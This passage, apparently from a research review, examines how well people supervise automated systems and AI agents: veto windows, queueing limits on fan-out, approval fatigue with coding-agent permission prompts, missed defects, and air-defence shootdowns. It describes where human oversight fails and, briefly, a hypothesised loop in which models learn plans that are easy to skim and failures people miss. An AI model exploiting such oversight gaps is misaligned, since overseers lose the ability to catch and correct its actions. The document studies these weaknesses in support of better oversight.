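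People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in reasoning written by GPT-5 and showed it to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the sound examples. With the format they liked best, which set out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 19.2% of the sound examples. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best kept them from following wrong advice.

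### What the averages hide

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with an AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which usually counts as small. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

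When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. In one set of experiments, an AI identified 73% of bird pictures correctly, people 81%, and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored only 55% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

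That is discouraging for veto windows, since organisations often automate a decision because the machine makes it better or faster than a person. But it doesn't show that a veto is worthless, because most of these experiments measured overall performance rather than the harm prevented.

The newer evidence on generative AI is slightly more favorable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review by the same three researchers, covers 420 papers and found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But people can make such gains just by deferring more to a good machine, so the finding doesn't show that they caught more errors. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

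### Reviewing an agent's work

AI agents that browse the web or operate a computer usually leave a trace, a record of their steps and the reasons they gave for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people use these traces. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a technology company.

In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find a youth price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. A small guess was easy to miss in the long, repetitive trace.

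The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process looked reasonable. They had checked whether the approach made sense, but the error was in how the agent carried out one of the steps.

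For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The reported averages are detailed enough to work out how many answers of each kind people rejected:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
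| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful improvement. The gain came entirely from participants accepting two more correct answers. The hit rate stayed at 54%, and people who missed an error were now more confident that there was none. With 12 participants, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the list could plausibly have made people more confident. The researchers based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly reported as met got a green tick. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent, and they too were often highly confident while missing defects.

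Even the faster reviews took nearly four minutes. A supervisor with seconds to decide could not use either interface in this way.

### Two displays for a ten-second window

Suppose that security software is about to disconnect a hospital's server because it appears to be leaking patient records. A supervisor has ten seconds to stop it. One possible display gives a confidence score:

> Disconnect server 14. Confidence: 94%.

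Another gives the fact on which the decision turns:

> Disconnect server 14. It is sending records to Northgate Storage, which is not an approved recipient.

If the score is accurate, the chance of a mistake is 6%. The supervisor can compare this with the threshold at which a veto becomes worthwhile, but the software could make the same comparison without a supervisor. About a quarter of the 90 participants who told Bansal and colleagues that they had used the AI's confidence described such a cut-off, mostly between 80% and 100% confidence. A score can also show which actions deserve a closer look, but this is of limited use when the supervisor hardly has time to look.

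With the second display, a supervisor who knows the hospital moved its backups to Northgate that morning can see the mistake almost at once. Recognising a name is far quicker than investigating the server's traffic, so the display meets the condition from the maze experiments. It also lets the supervisor use knowledge the software lacks. A supervisor who has never heard of Northgate gains much less, unless the same screen shows a current list of suppliers.

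An explanation shown during a veto window has to be short. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people took to reconsider a choice after seeing an AI's suggestion. The baseline was about 4 seconds. Highlighting the important features multiplied the time by 1.9, a bar chart by 3.2 and a written description by 4, which would make about 8, 13 and 16 seconds. A chart or written description would therefore take a typical reader longer than the window allows. People also took only about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice, so they probably pay the least attention to an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

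Choosing which fact to show is the difficult part. If the security software chooses it, the display may leave out whatever the software has overlooked, as the list of ingredients did in the meal experiment. The designers could instead work out in advance what would make a disconnection a mistake, and take the relevant fact from a source the software doesn't control, such as the hospital's own list of suppliers. That would catch only the kinds of mistake they had thought of. If server 14 also runs the alarms in intensive care and nobody thought to include that, a supervisor who correctly confirms that Northgate is not an approved recipient will let the disconnection go ahead.

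## How many automated agents one person can supervise

The hospital supervisor had ten seconds to make one decision and no other tasks, but an organisation that runs dozens of agents will want each supervisor to cover several. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of agents one person can supervise effectively at once. American civil rules let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026). In a 2021 military exercise, one person commanded a swarm of more than 100 robots. The figures differ so much mainly because they describe different kinds of work.

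### The basic estimate

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. In each cycle a robot takes up only the interaction time, so

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

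If a robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, its cycle lasts 70 seconds. One person can fit seven such interactions into that cycle, so they can supervise seven robots, a number called the fan-out.

The estimate of 7 robots is an upper limit, because it assumes that the person never rests and that the robots need help exactly in turn. Olsen and Goodrich also expect each interaction to take more effort as robots are added, because the person has to choose which robot to help and then work out its situation, which they think probably limits fan-out more than anything else. If an interaction takes 20 seconds instead of 10, the estimate falls from 7 to 4. A designer can also raise the estimate without improving anything by making the robots slower, since a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle and a person can ignore it for longer.

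### Time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that the formula leaves out most of the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator. It may wait in a queue while the operator helps another vehicle. It waits during the interaction, while the operator decides what to do. It also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. They count the decision as part of the interaction time and add the other two delays:

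fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting, one person in the example can still supervise 7 robots. If each robot also spends 5 seconds in the queue and 15 seconds unnoticed, the number drops to 3.

Twelve people then supervised four simulated drones each, on a mission to destroy air defences. Unnoticed problems caused by far the longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 seconds waiting in the queue. In the most automated version of the task, the drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Including the delays lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% in that version and by up to 67% in the others.

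Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. With the veto, operators didn't have to arm and fire, but they still had to notice when a mission plan had gone wrong. The experiment also measured delays, and a short delay doesn't show that an operator would have vetoed the right strikes.

### What the simulator studies counted

In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect missiles in flight to new targets while doing other tasks. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Cummings and Mitchell cite this and other studies to support a rule of thumb that operators perform worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time.

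Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared nine studies in which the highest workable number of vehicles ranged from 1 to 12. Operators who had to approve the automation's decisions (management by consent) could manage 4 or 5. The number rose to between 8 and 12 only in studies with management by exception, where the automation acts unless the operator vetoes it, or with even more automation. This is weak evidence that vetoes let one person supervise more vehicles, because the researchers assigned the levels of automation afterwards and classed the mission decisions in the missile study, which produced the figure of 12, as management by consent. Those missiles navigated entirely by themselves, which probably explains the high number better than any veto does.

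Most of the nine studies also relied on experts' impressions that the operators were coping. In one study, operators came to accept the drones' usually correct proposals automatically, and attacks on non-targets increased. An operator can therefore keep several drones busy while catching few of their mistakes.

Later numbers depend just as much on the task. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could monitor the technical health of up to 15 drones, but the researchers had to study control of the mission separately. Operators in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* managed three drones fairly easily but found more than six difficult, largely because interactions between the drones multiplied, from 3 possible pairs among three drones to 21 among seven.

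Sudden changes in the number of agents also affect how well a person can supervise them. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms and asked them the colour of a drone that had vanished. Accuracy fell when a clip had 8 or 12 more drones than the one before, but changed little after smaller steps. Supervisors may therefore perform worst when an attack sets off many automated responses at once.

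### Commanding a group and vetting its members

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" At a US Army training site, a commander in a virtual-reality headset sent a swarm of more than 100 ground robots and drones, some of them simulated, through a mock town. Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing and other signs of workload. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 workload estimates indicated overload. The study covered just two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system.

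The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software could pick the robots and plan their routes. Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University. Other members of the team changed batteries and watched for safety problems. When a robot recognised a tag representing an enemy, it could respond without asking the commander.

The exercise shows that one trained person can direct a large group, but it didn't test whether that person could veto the members' individual actions. If each of 100 robots proposed one action every ten minutes, a proposal would arrive every 6 seconds on average. A commander who needed 8 seconds for each would fall steadily behind.

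### A queue with a deadline

For a veto, the useful measure is the share of actions the supervisor can decide on before the window closes. Suppose a request takes 8 seconds on average to handle, the window is 10 seconds, and each agent makes a request about every 100 seconds. By the basic formula, one person could then supervise 12 agents.

The simplest queue model, known as M/M/1, has one person handling requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, and handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The chance that a request takes more than t seconds from arrival to decision is then

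e^(−(1/8 − 1/a)·t)

where a is the average gap between requests in seconds. With t set to 10, the results are:

| Agents | Average gap between requests | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average time to a decision | Requests that overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queue | – | – | 8 seconds | 29% |
| 2 | 50 seconds | 16% | 9.5 seconds | 35% |
| 5 | 20 seconds | 40% | 13 seconds | 47% |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 80% | 40 seconds | 78% |

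A supervisor of ten agents would stop only 22% of wrong actions, even with perfect judgement, because the rest would run before the supervisor decided. The rule of thumb that supervisors should be busy at most 70% of the time would help little, since a supervisor at that limit would still miss the deadline on 69% of requests.

The exponential distribution accounts for most of the overruns when there are few agents. If every request took exactly 8 seconds, none would overrun without a queue, and about 13% would overrun with two agents. With ten agents, 76% would still overrun, because nearly all of the delay comes from waiting in the queue.

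The model also keeps expired requests in line, so the supervisor spends time on actions that have already happened. If the software cleared each request the moment it expired, only 41% would overrun with ten agents. A better design might start the countdown only when a request reaches the front of the line. If the supervisor moved on whenever a countdown ended, overruns would fall to 29%, and actions would wait only about 5 seconds on average before their countdown began. That delay matters little unless the action is very urgent, such as intercepting a missile.

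It is probably too optimistic to assume that requests arrive at random. Agents that run the same software may all react to the same event, and a burst of requests produces longer queues than the same number arriving at random.

### Several AI agents at once

Software developers now face a version of this problem. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at a research organisation who regularly ran several AI coding agents at once. Eight said they usually ran three sessions, and each developer's normal maximum was between three and eight. One also described handing small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and this kind of delay also dominated the drone experiment.

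Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which ones need attention. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tasks 63% faster and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. However, the developers didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard apparently reduced the time agents spent unnoticed but didn't make their work easier to check.

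A person cannot read fast enough to check everything that even one coding agent produces. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an adult reads about 5.

These developers can be slow to respond because an agent that waits for an answer usually just loses time, whereas an agent subject to a veto carries on if nobody answers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures when AI agents interact. In the queue example, saturation begins when requests arrive more often than once every 8 seconds. The backlog then grows for as long as the rush lasts, unless expired requests drop out of the queue. If they do, more and more actions run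 without review.

### Grouping requests

Grouping agents makes them easier to command. In the study that began with three drones and later went above six, operators who directed teams of drones no longer had to manage each aircraft. For vetoes, the benefit depends on how much longer a person takes to judge a group than a single request. If the ten agents' requests arrive in pairs that take 8 seconds each to judge, overruns fall from 78% to 47%, but at 12 seconds per pair they fall only to 72%.

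A supervisor can review two requests almost as quickly as one when a single fact settles both, as when two servers are sending records to the same unapproved company. When the requests have little in common, the supervisor must check each one or risk letting a wrong action through with a correct one. Rejecting both raises the false veto rate instead.

### Ranking requests

Ranking requests by risk doesn't reduce the supervisor's work, but it can affect which actions go unreviewed. Suppose software lets the riskiest fifth of the ten agents' requests interrupt all the others. Those requests would overrun the veto window 35% of the time, as if the supervisor had only two agents, while the others would wait even longer.

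The gain is real only if most of the wrong actions are in that fifth. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a guard whose security system shows whichever camera detects the most movement. In a storm, the guard sees trees waving in the car park. Showing every camera in turn avoids this but may miss a fast intruder, and letting the guard choose takes up the guard's attention.

The timing of a warning also affects which errors supervisors make. *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) describes software that tracked operators' eye movements and flashed a warning when it predicted that they would let a drone fly into a hazard. In an earlier test, such warnings had cut errors by more than half. Warnings that came as soon as a hazard arose led to more errors of memory and planning, where people saw the problem, turned to something else and didn't get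 back to it in time. Later warnings led to more errors of perception. A long veto window could cause errors of memory and planning if supervisors put off the decision.

Agents can also make waiting less disruptive. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), AI agents choose a supplier without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. They can search for the date, ask a person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent that can do other work while it waits for consent may not need a veto window.

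### Supervising by policy

The largest reduction comes from settling routine cases in advance. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, does this with an automated classifier that checks each command and blocks those that look harmful, so the user doesn't have to approve every one. Anthropic reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. It also reports that in internal tests the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through the requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro typically runs three or four sessions this way, but still reviews work that affects other teams.

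Before the feature existed, the same engineer had built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. With the ten agents in the queue example, that would leave one request every 100 seconds, and 32% would overrun a ten-second window. But the remaining requests are likely to be harder, and if they take 20 seconds each on average, 67% would overrun, almost the same share as without the prototype. With a 60-second window, only 9% would. Reducing the number of requests therefore helps most when the organisation also gives people longer to consider the rest.

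The other 90% of actions never reach the supervisor, so if the policy wrongly treats a harmful action as routine, nobody can veto it. Someone has to check samples of those actions afterwards and correct the policy, a job that has no ten-second deadline.

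## Field data from AI agents and other automated systems

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may run a particular command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

A 97% approval rate could come from careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. Users may also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. But the gap does show that people who approve nearly every command still readily reject the same agent's plans.

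Many users have also stopped answering the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (direct instructions to the computer) run without asking. About 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

### One dangerous command

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests that are nearly all harmless. To measure it, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of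 the same commands.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Each saw only one planted command, and rarity alone makes people miss more, as it does in visual search. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless the vendor placed the command at random, part of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect which testers got that far. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in a low human score.

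The 13.6% hit rate and the 3% everyday rejection rate are close to the invented figures in the worked example. If the same people had both rates, and nearly all the commands they rejected in everyday use were harmless, they would be about 4.5 times as likely to stop a dangerous command as a harmless one. Their review would then be worth having only if the agent, left alone, did less than about 4.5 times as much good as harm. This is only a rough indication, because the two rates come from different people in different conditions.

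The testers also tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the automated reviewer. The reviewer let 116 through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or 5%. A person placed behind such a reviewer would probably catch less than 13.6% of the dangerous commands it let through.

These prompts required a tester's approval before a command could run. Under a veto rule, the command would also have run whenever a tester failed to respond, so the hit rate might have been even lower. On the other hand, testers had a reason to approve quickly, because approval got the agent moving again, and a fixed countdown would not give them that reason.

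### Better results with plainer requests

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each permission request described the action in everyday language.

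Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the oversteps and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. People can evidently make useful refusals in about the length of a short veto window if they understand the request and objectionable requests are common.

Approving some of the oversteps may not have been a mistake. In this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the oversteps.

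Another group saw only the 10 actions that a language model had flagged, including all 7 oversteps, and blocked 53.9% of the oversteps. Raising the share of oversteps among the requests from 39% to 70% brought no visible benefit, contrary to the assumption in the filter example in the section on visual search.

A third group set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the requests arrived. They then approved 67% of the oversteps they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

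Policies save a supervisor's attention only if somebody commits to a rule. Most of Yan's participants avoided committing to one, while many Claude Code users committed to rules that allow almost anything. Neither habit supports letting individual users set an organisation's policy.

### Interrupting a running agent

Users who let a coding agent run without approving each action are on the loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users worked this way in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's stretch of work between a user's message and its next stop.

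Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work. That is plausible, but some of the difference follows almost automatically, because a user who approves every step can refuse a step when prompted and seldom needs to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than a wrong action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to continue alone. An interruption rate of 9% can't show what share of wrong actions users catch without a count of the wrong actions that nobody interrupted.

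Independent data suggest that people object far more often after the agent has finished than while it is working. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting that it failed. These developers were early adopters, and a language model classified their messages, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

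Speed is one likely reason. The median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to follow the work and decide that it is going wrong. A finished result is also easier to judge than an unfinished one, because the developer can run it.

Programmers lose little by objecting late. The developers could discard code before adding it to the project, and they kept only 59% of what the agents wrote. A missile strike cannot be undone, but Anthropic estimated that just 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. For most of the rest, a reliable way to undo an action may be more useful than a ten-second veto window, because people already scrutinize results.

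People who push back often can still miss serious problems. Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents wrote practically all the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it themselves. Users pushed back about equally often in both cases. A program can run correctly and still be insecure, so running it won't reveal the weakness.

### Checks that miss the defect

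*Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment in which people overlooked a coding agent's defects while feeling sure of the result, recorded what participants did before accepting the work. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a silent defect that they missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

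Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had simply accepted the agent's work:

| What participants did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk that the task's requirements raised | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
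| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Most of the failures came from checking the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Participants who asked the agent to "check" its own code left the agent to decide what might be wrong.

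Catching a defect also took time. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing, so an auditor who measured activity could easily have misjudged them.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a silent defect came straight after one that had failed the automatic checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second result comes from only six people, and participants did about as well overall on silent defects after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%). The researchers call the finding suggestive, and it could easily disappear in a larger experiment.

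It also conflicts with the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which students who had seen the aid fail kept checking thoroughly through a long run of correct diagnoses. Those students always knew which readings to open, whereas the programmers had to invent a new test for each task. People may also learn to rely on the automatic checks when they see those checks expose a failure.

Showing participants their own misses may have had a more lasting effect. Halfway through the session, they learned which of their first three solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone received the feedback at the same point.

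### Overriding too often

The testers who approved dangerous commands intervened too little. Other workplaces have the opposite problem, or appear to.

In many hospitals, software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and the doctor can override the warning. Override rates for these alerts ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. The roles are the reverse of those in a veto window, since software flags a person's decision, but the person faces the same stream of mostly unimportant requests. One academic medical centre had 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode exactly those alerts would have an override rate of 92% and make no mistakes, so a high rate alone doesn't show negligence. The danger is that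 doctors dismiss some of the other 8% out of habit. After the hospital redesigned the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%, doctors accepted the system more readily.

The form of an alert seems to matter a great deal. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used the levels for different kinds of problem, and a mandatory alert presumably left the doctor little choice, so the differences don't only reflect how much attention doctors paid. Still, reminders, which doctors could ignore without consequence, had almost no effect, and the announcement that opens a veto window can usually be ignored in the same way.

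*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare randomised test of the right to override, run at a Chinese company whose software decides how much stock to put in each of its more than 59,000 vending machines. Of the 553 workers in the test, some couldn't change the software's decisions, some could change them freely, and some could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

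Workers who could override the system freely cut inventory by 1.95%, but sales also fell by 1.19%. With a cap on overrides, inventory fell by 1.28% with no loss of sales, because workers chose better products to override. Experienced workers gained the most from the cap. The workers' judgement was evidently useful, but without a cap they also made weaker overrides that reduced its benefit.

A cap on vetoes would help a supervisor whose false veto rate is too high, but not the testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. It could be disastrous if a machine suddenly began making many mistakes. A safer version might pause the whole system when the supervisor reaches the cap, since a burst of vetoes is a sign that something is wrong.

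Other field studies also found that human judgement can add to an algorithm's. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, shop managers ordered more of a popular item than a simple algorithm recommended, and interviews suggested that they were anticipating demand the algorithm had not yet detected. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which child-protection workers decided which reports to investigate. When the workers could see an algorithm's prediction, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but didn't follow the predictions mechanically. Grimon and Mills also calculate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, unlike the average combination in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues.

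The child-protection workers made each decision themselves, using the algorithm's predictions as advice. The trial therefore shows that people can still exercise their own judgement when they are given a prediction, but it does not show that they could do so with only seconds to stop an automated action.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's ironies of automation, including the loss of unused skills, to AI agents. They also argue that repeated requests wear down supervisors' attention, and that smooth, confident summaries give supervisors little reason to look further.

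Developers often train AI models on human feedback, so Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired supervisor's approvals may become training data, a danger Bainbridge could not have foreseen. If training rewards approval, models may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim and hard to question. They may even learn which failures people are unlikely to notice. In the tester experiment, 86% of the dangerous commands would have gone into such data as approved. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it. Its extent depends on whether developers treat approvals as evidence of good work.

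The argument's short-term claim is that attention declines during a session. The fall from 17% to 5% supports this, subject to the doubts about who reached the later prompts, but rest or a change of task might well reverse such a decline. The long-term claim is that months of supervising agents make people worse at supervising them, and the field data give this little support. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects, though 36 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

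Those comparisons can't settle the matter, because people who have used agents for a long time differ from newcomers in other ways. They may also still have skills they learned before they used agents, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's plants. Programming skill mattered in the same experiment, where beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. If supervising agents erodes programming skill, or keeps beginners from acquiring it, oversight should get worse. A fair test would follow the same people for a year or more.

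Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change. The reply is reasonable, but the improvement after feedback in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people can adapt within an hour when they find out what they missed. Users can't adapt this way if they never learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

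Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose don't depend on a supervisor's willpower. They include breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors, and not letting people approve work if they benefit from its approval. An organisation could also track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

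### Where scrutiny survives

A user who reads a plan can compare it with what they asked for. They review one plan instead of possibly dozens of commands, and rejecting it early saves work later. Permission prompts lack these advantages. Each one shows a technical command that looks much like the last, and refusing it delays the job.

The cap on vending overrides worked differently, by making workers choose which objections mattered most. After a visible failure, programmers had a new reason to doubt the next piece of code. In each case, people had a reason to think a particular decision was worth the effort, but the evidence ranges from a randomised trial with 553 workers to a comparison based on six programmers.

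A designer could use this by moving most of the review to the plan. A supervisor would approve the plan without a deadline, and the agent would then carry it out. Software would announce only the actions that depart from the plan, each with a veto window. The supervisor would get few announcements and would already know what the agent was supposed to be doing when a countdown began. For example, a command to delete a database would stand out if the approved plan was to change a button's colour.

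The arrangement would fail when the plan is sound but the agent carries it out badly. The agent that guessed a youth price for the Seattle Aquarium and the one that ignored refunds were both following sensible plans. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. People who have approved a plan carefully may feel that they have finished reviewing, so someone would still have to test the results.

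## Accident inquiries into air-defence shootdowns

Unlike a programmer reviewing an agent's code, an air-defence crew can't undo a mistake, and may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire. When a crew shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft, its government usually holds an inquiry, so these decisions are among the best documented that supervisors of automated weapons have made.

The US Army's Patriot system fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator has a veto window. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

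American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three aircrew died.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit the Tornado and killed both crew. The aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

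The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The battery queried the target through the identification friend or foe system (IFF), to which a friendly aircraft should automatically reply with a code, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, which the rules allowed.

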